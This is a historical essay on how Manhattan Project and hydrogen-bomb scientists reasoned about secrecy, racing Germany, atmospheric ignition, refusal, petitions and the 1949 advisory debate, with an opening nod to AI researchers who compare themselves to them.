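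People who work on AI often compare themselves with these scientists. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) recalled meeting a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 per cent and explained staying in the job by saying "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Nielsen, who has worked on AI himself, advised his audience to judge the participants in the Manhattan Project only after working out how each of them reasoned at the time. Later justifications, such as the decades without nuclear war, played little part in what most participants first decided.

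### Szilard's secrecy and his letter

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, was crossing a London street in September 1933 when he realised how a nuclear chain reaction might work. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would keep the reaction going. Szilard had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he could see that his idea might lead to such weapons. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty. He explained in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) that this was the only way to keep the patent from becoming public.

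In late 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and Szilard began asking physicists outside Germany to stop publishing their results. He believed that Germany would build a bomb if it could. Enrico Fermi, who had just left Fascist Italy for New York, put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent, which he called remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi told him that 10 per cent is not remote if one may die of it. Fermi agreed to stop publishing, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. In April 1939 the group reported that uranium released several neutrons each time it split. Within days, German physicists wrote to their government about what this made possible.

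Szilard had more success in 1940. He and Fermi had found that carbon absorbs few neutrons, so a reactor could be built with graphite, which is cheap. Szilard insisted on keeping this secret, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. When the German physicist Walther Bothe made the same measurement in early 1941, he overestimated the absorption, probably because his graphite was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly attacked. This is one of the better examples of a scientist slowing a rival by keeping results secret, though historians disagree about how much difference it made, since some German scientists suspected the impurities and the army seems to have thought heavy water would be cheaper anyway.

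But secrecy can also give a project away. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so.

Szilard also responded to Germany by asking for an American programme. He helped draft a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which Albert Einstein signed. The letter warned that a uranium bomb might be possible and asked for government support for research. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which provided $6,000 at first and moved slowly for two years. He approved a serious effort only in October 1941, after a British committee found that a bomb was feasible. The British work grew out of a memorandum by two other refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls.

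Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that the scientists who campaigned for the bomb and then volunteered to build it may have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That could be true of the group, because the United States would have struggled to justify such spending in peacetime. It is much less plausible of Szilard alone, because even without his letter to Roosevelt, the British report would probably still have reached the president.

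### The race with Germany

The scientists were racing against Germany, which had more or less dropped out. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale bomb programme. Belfield gives three reasons. The physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Finally, the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, was not appointed until that September, so nearly all of the project's work came after the German decision.

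The Allies could have corrected the mistake earlier. By early 1944, British intelligence had concluded that Germany was not doing large-scale work on a bomb, but Groves did not think the evidence was strong enough. In November 1944, an American mission led by the physicist Samuel Goudsmit seized German scientists' papers in Strasbourg, which showed that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. In his book *Alsos* (1947), Goudsmit recalled telling an American officer it was wonderful that the Americans would not have to use theirs. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they were going to use it.

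Most of the scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, did not see these reports, and the fear lasted. In June 1945, a group of colleagues in Chicago wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the war in Europe.

The scientists may still have been right to start. One reader of Belfield's article objected that in 1941 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and that even a modest chance of Hitler having the only one was terrible enough to justify a large effort. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew at first. But he criticizes them for not treating the question of whether Germany was still racing as urgent, and for continuing the work after they learned that it wasn't. Another reader pointed out that people become heavily invested in such projects, so good evidence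 that there is no race may come too late to stop them.

The same thing happened in the late 1950s, when American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years and the United States hurried to build its own. A secret estimate in 1961 found that the Soviets had four. Belfield concedes that officials sometimes underestimate a rival too, as the Americans did when they expected the first Soviet atomic bomb to take about a decade, and he doesn't claim to have shown which error is more common. So a leader who says he is in a race may be right, but he should be able to say what evidence he has and how recently he checked it.

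### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In July 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, soon to become director of Los Alamos, gathered a small group in Berkeley to work out how to design an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the bomb might destroy the world. A nuclear explosion is so hot that nitrogen nuclei in the surrounding air might fuse and release more energy. If that energy heated the next layer of air enough for its nitrogen to fuse as well, the reaction would spread around the planet.

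This could happen only if the hot air gained energy at least as fast as it lost it. Fusing nitrogen would add energy, while fast electrons in the air would lose energy by giving off radiation, most of which would escape. Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, soon found that Teller had made some unjustified assumptions, and that the air should lose energy much faster than it gained it.

Before this was settled, Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the project's research in Chicago. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton wrote that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending human life. He and Oppenheimer agreed that nobody should ever make a bomb unless the calculations showed firmly that it could not explode the air or the sea. If Compton remembered this accurately, the two men were unusual among leaders in naming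 beforehand a finding that would make them stop, whatever their rivals did.

The fullest written account of the calculation, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first nuclear test. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than anyone expected, and still found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at about 1.6, at around 100 billion degrees. No bomb then planned could reach that temperature, and a further source of energy loss would make the fire impossible even there. Yet they admitted that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment, and they recommended more work.

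The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959, told a different story. In her account, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. People still cite this as the first time anyone set a tolerable probability for human extinction.

There are good reasons to doubt the figure Buck attributed to Compton. The surviving calculation compares energy gained with energy lost, and nobody has found a wartime document that converts this into a probability. Compton's memoir, published three years before the interview, describes a demand for certainty and doesn't give the figure. When the story resurfaced in the 1970s, Bethe replied that ignition had been impossible, not just unlikely. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or Compton may have given an offhand number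 to convey how small the risk was.

Bethe was right about the physics, but the safety of the decision also depended on the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, which their equations could not measure. In 1954 the same laboratory overlooked a reaction in one of its hydrogen bombs, which exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. The night before the first test in July 1945, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. He was probably joking, though Groves was annoyed. A handful of physicists had settled the question among themselves, and everyone else on earth was exposed to the risk without knowing it.

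### Rotblat left and Wilson stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944. He disliked the idea of using science to make a weapon but had persuaded himself that the only way to stop Hitler using a bomb was to be able to retaliate with one. In a passage quoted in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), he wrote that he never imagined the Allies would use the bomb first, even on Germany.

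*Rotblat Account* describes Rotblat's shock when Groves remarked at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. Rotblat is the only source for the conversation, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge, and had run the project on that basis. When Rotblat learned late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its own bomb, he asked to go home.

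Security officers then accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets, and produced a thick file as evidence. Rotblat showed that most of it was invented, and the chief of intelligence at Los Alamos conceded that it was worthless. But the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

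Rotblat asked colleagues, both before and after he left the project, why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the theory was right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work. He may have been too harsh, since he could not have questioned most of them.

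Robert Wilson, who led the experimental physics division at Los Alamos, had scruples. He had leaned towards pacifism before the war and had joined because of Germany. In the project's last winter he organised a meeting called "The Impact of the Gadget on Civilization", "gadget" being the code word for the bomb. Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of holding it, then came and spoke. He argued that nations would soon meet to found the United Nations, and that if they did so without knowing about the bomb, the next war would be fought with it. He thought the best hope for peace was to finish the weapon and let the world see it. Wilson was convinced and went back to work.

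Wilson did not leave even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. In the documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981), he said he could not understand why, given what he believed. He recalled that people were not thinking about leaving, and that he and his colleagues had worked like automatons. Hiroshima horrified him. He then helped organise the scientists who campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, and gave up weapons work for good.

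The two men had similar values and, by December 1944, could have had much the same information about Germany. Rotblat's situation made it easier for him to leave. He was a foreigner with a university post in Liverpool, and his friend James Chadwick, who headed the British team, could arrange his departure. Wilson ran a division, and dozens of people depended on him to finish on time. He looks a little like the hurried students in Darley and Batson's experiment, who failed to stop to help although they were on their way to do something good. But circumstances can't fully explain why Rotblat left, because other members of the British team could also have gone home but didn't.

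### The Franck Report and the panel's reply

By the spring of 1945 the scientists in Chicago had finished most of their work on the bomb and had more time to think. James Franck, a German physicist and Nobel laureate, led a committee of seven that included Szilard. According to The Atlantic, Franck had helped introduce poison gas on the battlefield in the First World War and had come to regret it deeply. The committee finished its report on 11 June.

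*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) started from the practical claim that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. Other countries already understood the basic physics, so secrecy would delay them by a few years at most. The report expected them to overcome the American lead in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949.

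They then concluded that dropping the first bombs on Japan without warning looked unwise, whether or not an international agreement on nuclear weapons was possible. If an agreement was possible, they argued, a surprise attack would ruin it, because nobody would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. It would be better to show the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was not possible, an arms race would start as soon as the world learned that the bomb worked, and the United States should delay that moment to build up its lead.

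This argument was more about national interest than the morality of killing civilians. The committee did not rule out dropping the bomb on Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved. The report's greatest weakness is that it contains very little about how to end the war, which was what the government most wanted to know.

Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told him falsely that Stimson was out of town. Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. The Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy, had already recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

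The committee's Scientific Panel consisted of the physicists Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. Stimson's office asked them whether a demonstration could work. They replied on 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used and inviting suggestions on how to cooperate. They also said they had no special competence to solve the political and military problems the bomb created.

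Officials had already raised practical objections to a demonstration. The bomb might fail, which would encourage Japan to fight on, and the United States had few to spare. If the Americans announced a site in Japan, the Japanese could move prisoners of war there. Later events give the panel some support. Even after Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the Soviet declaration of war, Japan's inner war council was split evenly over whether to accept the Allied terms, so an explosion in a desert seems unlikely to have persuaded the members who held out. But the panel answered a narrow question in five days, and nobody seems to have asked it to compare the bomb with other ways of ending the war, such as offering clearer terms of surrender or waiting for the Soviet Union to attack.

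On 21 June the Interim Committee agreed with the panel and chose to target a war plant surrounded by other buildings, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. It also kept a weaker version of the panel's advice on allies, recommending that Truman mention the weapon when he met them in Germany. In July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. Committee member Ralph Bard of the Navy Department wrote on 27 June that Japan should have two or three days' warning, but his objection had no effect even though it reached the decision-makers in time.

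### The petition and the poll

Szilard had already tried to reach the President that spring through James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, but Byrnes refused to pass on his memorandum. In July Szilard wrote a petition asking Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed this first version, and he then rewrote it to win more support.

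The final version, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), had 70 signatures, including his own. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing those terms, had refused to surrender. Even then, they asked him to consider his moral responsibilities first. They warned that a country that set the precedent of using the bomb might bear responsibility for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

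Szilard did not expect his petition to work. In the *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), he told colleagues that scientists should go on record even if the chance of influencing events was small. He wrote that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis and did not accept the excuse that protest would have been useless, and that American scientists could speak at far less risk. He had disliked similar reasoning in Berlin in the early 1930s, where people asked what good it would do to oppose Hitler, decided they would only lose their influence, and kept quiet.

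Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what the rest of the staff thought. In one afternoon that July, 150 people voted, about two-thirds of the academic staff he polled. Daniels reported the results in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945).

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
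| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

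Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, reads this as more than 80 per cent in favour of a demonstration, which is correct if the middle three options are added together. But the most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was ambiguous. It could mean an explosion over an empty bay, or bombing a base or a city and then pausing. Compton took the result as support for what was already planned and told his superiors that it matched his own preference. The United States did call on Japan to surrender after Hiroshima, but it dropped the second bomb three days later, which was hardly a real pause. Only 13 per cent of the voters opposed any military use in the war, so Szilard's first petition was well outside the majority view even in Chicago.

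### How Groves kept dissent from the people who decided

Groves believed that his job was to finish a weapon as fast as possible and that any scientist who interfered endangered soldiers' lives. His main tool was compartmentalisation, a rule that each worker should know only what the job required. The rule protected secrets, but it also kept most of the workforce from objecting to the bomb, because they didn't know they were making one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) adds that it diluted responsibility. Dennis Thompson calls the difficulty of assigning responsibility among many contributors the problem of many hands. It usually arises by accident in large organisations, but here the security rules made it much worse.

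Those who did know had trouble circulating the petition. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, many people signed it until the military stopped it on the grounds that it revealed that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Teller meant to circulate it but first asked Oppenheimer, who told him that scientists had no business meddling in that kind of politics. Teller later said he was ashamed to have listened, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

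Oppenheimer was not very consistent in telling Teller to avoid political advice, because only weeks before he had given such advice himself by signing the panel's recommendation in favour of military use. He seems to have believed that scientists should speak through official channels, and that using the bomb might shock the world into giving up war. The first belief mattered more, because he controlled whether the discussion spread at the laboratory where it would have been most awkward for Groves. After the war he told Truman that he had blood on his hands, and Truman replied that he himself had made the decision.

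Groves insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels as well. It went from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves. The order to drop the bombs went out on 25 July, while the petition was still moving between them. In August, Groves sent it to Stimson's office, where an assistant marked it secret and filed it without Truman ever seeing it.

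At the same time, Groves was collecting evidence against Szilard, the petition's author. On 4 July he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, asking what Szilard had told him in Washington in 1943. Cherwell answered that Szilard had been discreet "to the point of brusqueness" and had mostly worried about a future arms race. The letters are in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*. The army also kept lists sorting the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials probably used these lists to retaliate. Few of the signers worked on weapons after the war, though some had no wish to.

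Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the Franck Report, remembered feeling that a soundproof wall surrounded the scientists. Hearing them might not have changed Truman's decision. The main condition in Szilard's petition was that the United States publish its terms and give Japan a chance to refuse. The Allies published terms in the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July, and Japan did not accept them. Szilard could have called the declaration inadequate because it did not mention the bomb or the future of the emperor, but Truman could have read the petition and sincerely thought he had met its demands.

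Szilard later doubted whether the petition excused him. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *Leo Szilard war criminal* (2014) describes a satirical story Szilard wrote, in which the Soviet Union wins a war and tries him for his part in the bomb. His defence cites the petition, and the Russian prosecutor answers that anyone should have known Groves would never pass it on.

Two decisions in the summer of 1945 show that people with enough authority could still change what happened. Groves wanted to bomb Kyoto, which his advisers had placed at the top of the target list. Stimson, who had visited the city and knew its importance to Japanese culture, struck it off, and he went to Truman when the military kept asking to put it back. Kyoto survived, and Nagasaki was later added to the list. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without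 his express permission. He told his cabinet he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people. Groves had been preparing a third bomb for later that month.

Until then, nobody had clearly decided separately on the use of each bomb. Groves wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that Truman had essentially decided not to interfere with existing plans. Groves was not a neutral witness, since this account made his own role look larger. But the order of 25 July authorised the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, without requiring the President to approve each one. A conscientious President therefore had to step in to prevent the next attack.

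### Fuchs and Hall

Two physicists at Los Alamos broke the law to get around Groves's restrictions. One, Klaus Fuchs, was a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941 and continued at Los Alamos, where he worked on the plutonium bomb. He believed that the Western Allies were letting Germany and the Soviet Union destroy each other, and that the Soviets deserved to know about the bomb. In his 1950 confession, he said he had divided his mind into compartments, one for friendship and one for spying. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, and he served nine.

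Theodore Hall was 18 when he joined the project. In October 1944 he went on leave to New York, where he offered the Soviets what he knew about the bomb's design. Hall later said he had feared what the United States might do with a nuclear monopoly, especially if an economic depression after the war pushed it towards fascism. American codebreakers identified him, but the government could not use their evidence in court without revealing its source, and it never charged him.

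The first Soviet bomb, in 1949, closely copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Belfield credits espionage with letting the Soviets catch up in only four years. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that without it they would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952. The Soviets were also held back by a shortage of uranium, which stolen designs could not solve.

The spies therefore changed the course of events more than the petition did. It is very hard to say whether they changed it for better or worse. Hall thought he had helped to prevent an American nuclear attack, and nobody can rule that out. But Stalin had the bomb before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and some historians think it made him readier to approve the invasion. Fuchs and Hall could not have foreseen these consequences, and they gave nobody a chance to object. Franck and his colleagues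 also worried about an American monopoly, but they proposed international inspections, which would have bound the Soviet Union as well. Fuchs and Hall had the strong conviction and willingness to take personal risks that people often admire in a leader, yet they strengthened a dictator without asking him for anything in return.

### Did Rotblat's refusal matter?

Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb, as far as anyone can tell. Because he had to keep his reasons secret, he could not use it to persuade colleagues to follow him. The case that his departure mattered depends on what he did later. He moved into medical physics, helped to found the British Atomic Scientists Association, and calculated that the fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test was much worse than the public had been told. This work brought him together with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In 1957 he helped to start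 the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could talk privately about nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Pugwash probably did some good. Participants on both sides have said that its meetings helped prepare the way for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Most of the evidence for this is testimony from people who were involved, and both governments had their own reasons to sign. Inkstick's *The scientist who should have been featured in Oppenheimer* also treats Pugwash as a forerunner of the campaign behind the treaty banning nuclear weapons. That treaty came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

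Even if Pugwash mattered a great deal, Rotblat's decision to leave Los Alamos may not have. Rabinowitch and Szilard stayed with the project until the end of the war, and both became important figures in Pugwash. Scientists who had finished the bomb also founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and campaigned successfully to transfer control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian agency. Rotblat could probably have done much of his later work if he had stayed until August 1945. Leaving may have made him a more credible critic, but he did not publish his full account until 1985, after almost three decades of running or supporting Pugwash.

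Rotblat is an unusual example of someone who refused, and we remember him because he went on to win a Nobel Prize. Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* recounts that Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission and had barely escaped the Nazis, refused to join, saying "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The Italian physicist Franco Rasetti also turned down an invitation, and eventually gave up most of his physics for geology and botany. Neither refusal had any visible effect on the bomb or on arms control. Others may have refused without leaving any record. If we count everyone who refused, refusing usually had no effect on the weapon.

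That result came about partly because they refused separately. Los Alamos could replace one physicist, but hardly the heads of several divisions in the last months before the test. If Rotblat had been free to tell people in December 1944 that he was leaving because Germany had no bomb, Wilson might at least have thought about going too, judging by what he said later. Groves's security officers evidently saw this danger, since they let Rotblat leave but would not let him explain why. He accepted that condition in order to get out, and his silence made his departure much less useful than it could have been.

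Rotblat did not think his own character was a reliable safeguard. In 1985, four decades after he left, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation, because people seem to abandon their ideas of morality once a war begins. He thought it more important to prevent such a situation.

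## What happened when scientific leaders advised against the hydrogen bomb?

In 1945 Franck and Szilard had to press their objections on officials who didn't want to hear them. Four years later the people urging restraint had official standing. The government asked a committee of eminent scientists about the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, and they advised against building it. Their chairman was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war.

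The question of whether to build a hydrogen bomb came up because the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that this would take four or five years, which was about right. Herbert York was a physicist who became the first director of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, in 1952. He recalled that nearly everyone in government was astonished anyway, because they had forgotten the estimate or never heard it.

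Most of the proposed responses were to expand existing work, such as mining more uranium and making more atomic bombs. Edward Teller and his allies wanted a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. It would get most of its energy from fusing light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, and they expected it to be up to a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

### The committee's advice

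The Atomic Energy Commission, which was in charge of both nuclear weapons and reactors, called its nine scientific advisers to a special meeting on 29 and 30 October 1949. It asked them whether it was doing enough for the country's defence, whether the nation would use the hydrogen bomb if it could be built, and what the bomb would be worth compared with existing ones. The question about use was hardly a technical one, and this became important for Oppenheimer five years later.

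The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed only the Super and supported other work on nuclear weapons. Its members wanted more material for atomic bombs, more bombs suitable for the battlefield, and more work on the "booster", which uses a little fusion to make an ordinary atomic bomb more efficient. They gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years. York thought this showed they had been honest, since advisers trying to stop the project by exaggerating its difficulty would have given much lower odds.

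Once a fission bomb could ignite the fuel, designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium, a fairly cheap, heavy form of hydrogen. A bomb small enough for an aircraft might devastate hundreds of square miles. Few military targets are nearly that large, so the advisers concluded that using the Super would kill enormous numbers of civilians. All eight who attended agreed that it would be wrong to start an all-out effort to build it, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise.

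Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". They answered the objection that the Russians might build one anyway by arguing that an American programme would not deter them, and that the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example. They gave no reason to think Stalin would follow it, so the argument about retaliation, which didn't depend on his goodwill, was stronger.

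Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used harsher language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the President to refuse to develop it and also invite other countries to pledge the same. They thought such a pledge could work even without inspectors, because nobody could perfect the weapon without a test, which other countries would very probably detect.

### Why Truman went ahead

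The five commissioners split three to two. *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), a memorandum to the President, set out both positions. David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission, opposed the Super, as did Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth. Lilienthal thought Americans already relied too much on atomic weapons as a cheap answer to their security problems. Smyth argued, more practically, that a refusal would be easier to reverse than a programme going at full speed.

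The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling all weapons of mass destruction, and to build the Super if that failed or looked hopeless. Dean argued that publicly refusing to build it could give the Soviet Union a monopoly and would frighten Western Europe, without having any good effect on the Kremlin.

The military was firmer in its support for the hydrogen bomb. On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the Secretary of Defense that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. They added that an American refusal to build it would not stop anyone else from doing so, and that these considerations decisively outweighed any moral objection.

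Two days later Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, urged the President to proceed as fast as possible. He argued that the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation, and that if the United States later changed its mind, the Soviets might see that as hostile. He also pointed out that some of the same advisers had recommended research on fusion bombs in June 1945. Oppenheimer and Fermi had indeed both sat on the panel that made the recommendation.

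Truman seems to have had little real doubt about developing the hydrogen bomb, although he complained that the military was "blitzing" him into it, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. On 31 January 1950 he met Lilienthal and the Secretaries of State and Defense. Lilienthal wrote in his journal that the meeting took seven minutes. Another official present recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, was told they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

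In public, Truman announced only that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman, 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). Formally, he had ordered a study of whether the weapon was feasible. The officials who recommended the study saw that it might prejudge the larger decisions, and the National Security Council's *NSC 68* raises that question. It probably did prejudge them, because Oppenheimer's committee had already explained that nobody could find out whether the bomb worked without building and detonating one. By March, Truman had secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

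The advisers had also wanted the government to release enough information for the public to understand what was at stake. Truman instead told Lilienthal, in a letter now in the *Papers of Harry S Truman, President's Secretary's Files*, that he wanted no further official information released. He did accept the committee's recommendation to make more atomic bombs, and production rose substantially.

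### A technically sweet design

Truman had ordered a bomb that nobody knew how to make. Designers had planned to put a fission bomb at one end of a cylinder of deuterium and hoped the fusion reaction would travel along it like a flame. In August 1950, according to Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), it was still impossible to say whether any such weapon was feasible or worth the money. Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos during the war, said later that new calculations had shown the optimism of 1949 to be very shaky.

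The main problem was that the fuel lost heat too quickly to keep burning. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way around this by squeezing the fuel hard before igniting it. Nuclei packed closely together collide more often, so more of them can fuse before the fuel flies apart. In the Teller-Ulam design, radiation from a fission bomb reaches a separate store of fusion fuel ahead of the blast and compresses it. A fairly small fission bomb could then set off a fusion explosion of almost any size.

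The Americans tested the idea on 1 November 1952 with a device called Mike, which was far too bulky to use as a weapon. It released 10 megatons, the energy of 10 million tons of TNT.

By then Oppenheimer had dropped his opposition. A physicist who presented the new calculations to him in 1951, almost certainly John Wheeler, described the meeting in Web of Stories' *November 1, 1952*. A young colleague passed a roll of computer output through the window, the physicist stuck it to the blackboard, and Oppenheimer saw that the fuel would burn. In 1954 Oppenheimer testified that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that you argue about what to do with it only after it has succeeded.

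Wheeler remembered Oppenheimer as having thought the hydrogen bomb impossible, but in 1949 Oppenheimer had signed a report that rated it more likely than not to work. His moral objection then was that it would kill vast numbers of civilians, which was still true of the new design. Curiosity was also the reason Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos most often gave for staying.

Oppenheimer may have had respectable reasons for changing his mind. If the Americans had found a good design, the Soviets could find it too, which made it riskier to hold back. The United States was also at war in Korea, and the President had already decided to go ahead. The critic Diana Trilling noted in *The Oppenheimer Case* that Oppenheimer had offered to resign as chairman a few months after Truman's decision because he had opposed the programme. But in his testimony he emphasised how attractive the design was. If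 that was what moved him, his earlier objection was a weaker safeguard than it had seemed.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the Americans tested a version of the hydrogen bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. They expected the test, called Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15.

The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the lighter natural form of lithium, it produces tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen that fuses very easily. Most of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-7, which the designers had assumed would contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into helium and tritium and releases another neutron, so the bomb had much more usable fuel than they had expected.

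The designers badly wanted to predict the explosion's energy correctly, since their own colleagues were in bunkers and on ships nearby. A stronger conscience would not have helped them, because none of them suspected that anything was wrong. A better measurement of how lithium-7 reacts with fast neutrons could have caught the mistake, and a wide enough safety margin could have limited the harm. In the same series of tests, a device from York's laboratory had the opposite problem, producing only about a tenth of the energy its designers expected.

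Radioactive ash fell on people living on Rongelap, an atoll about 100 miles to the east, and burned their skin. American ships did not evacuate them for about two days. The ash also reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone the Americans had declared. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

The mistake about lithium caused only part of this harm. Forecasters had warned the night before that the winds were becoming less favourable, but the commanders went ahead. The Americans had evacuated Rongelap before much smaller tests in 1946 but did not do so for Bravo. The expected 6-megaton explosion would also have sent fallout towards the islanders, so more careful leaders could have spared them a good deal of harm even though they could not have corrected the mistake about lithium.

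### The hearing

Six weeks after Bravo, Oppenheimer went before a board that had to decide whether he could still see secret documents. Strauss, his opponent in 1949, now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. Its general manager was Kenneth Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition as Groves's deputy. In December 1953, Nichols had sent Oppenheimer a letter of charges. They concerned his communist friends and relatives before and during the war, his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and his supposed lack of enthusiasm for it after Truman had decided to develop it.

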